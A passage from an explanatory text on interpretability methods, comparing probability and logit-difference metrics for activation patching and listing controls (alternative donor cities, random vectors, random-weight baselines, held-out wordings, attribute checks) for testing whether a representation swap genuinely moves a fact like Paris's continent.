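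The result also depends on the metric. Two options are the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. With replaced names, the last token of the entity's name had 4.33 times as much total effect as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much by logit difference. The logit difference therefore gives weaker evidence that the last token is the main site of recall.

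Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If disrupting the prompt has already reduced the probability to almost zero, such a component can't reduce it much further. Logit difference avoids this limit, and Zhang and Nanda generally prefer it.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the highest joint effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may work together, so a peak found this way describes the group rather than its central layer.

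### Controls for a convincing swap

Suppose a researcher finds a swap that makes a model place Paris in Asia. The same swap with a different donor city should then place Paris on that city's continent, so Nairobi should change the answer to "Africa", Lima should change it to "South America", and Madrid should leave it as "Europe". A direction that only makes the model answer "Asia" would fail this test.

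Adding random vectors of the same size at the same token and layer shows whether the answer is easy to disturb. This control can miss the effect of a dormant direction found by a search, because a random vector is unlikely to activate that direction. The researcher should therefore also compare the swap with whole-state replacement and, inside an MLP layer, repeat the swap without the disconnected part. Running the same search on a model with random weights gives a stricter baseline, since any success there must come from the search.

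The test cities and the question wordings should both be absent from training. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names, so new wordings alone are not enough.

A swap that changes the continent of Paris should leave its country, language and coordinates the same. The researcher needs to report each of these separately, since an average like RAVEL's Iso score can hide a single attribute that changes with the continent. It also helps to decide in advance which other answers, such as the time zone, should change too.

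Finally, the researcher should have the model write freely about Paris for several sentences, with the edit applied at every mention of the city, and compare several continuations with and without the edit. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that success on the first token doesn't guarantee the expected full answer.
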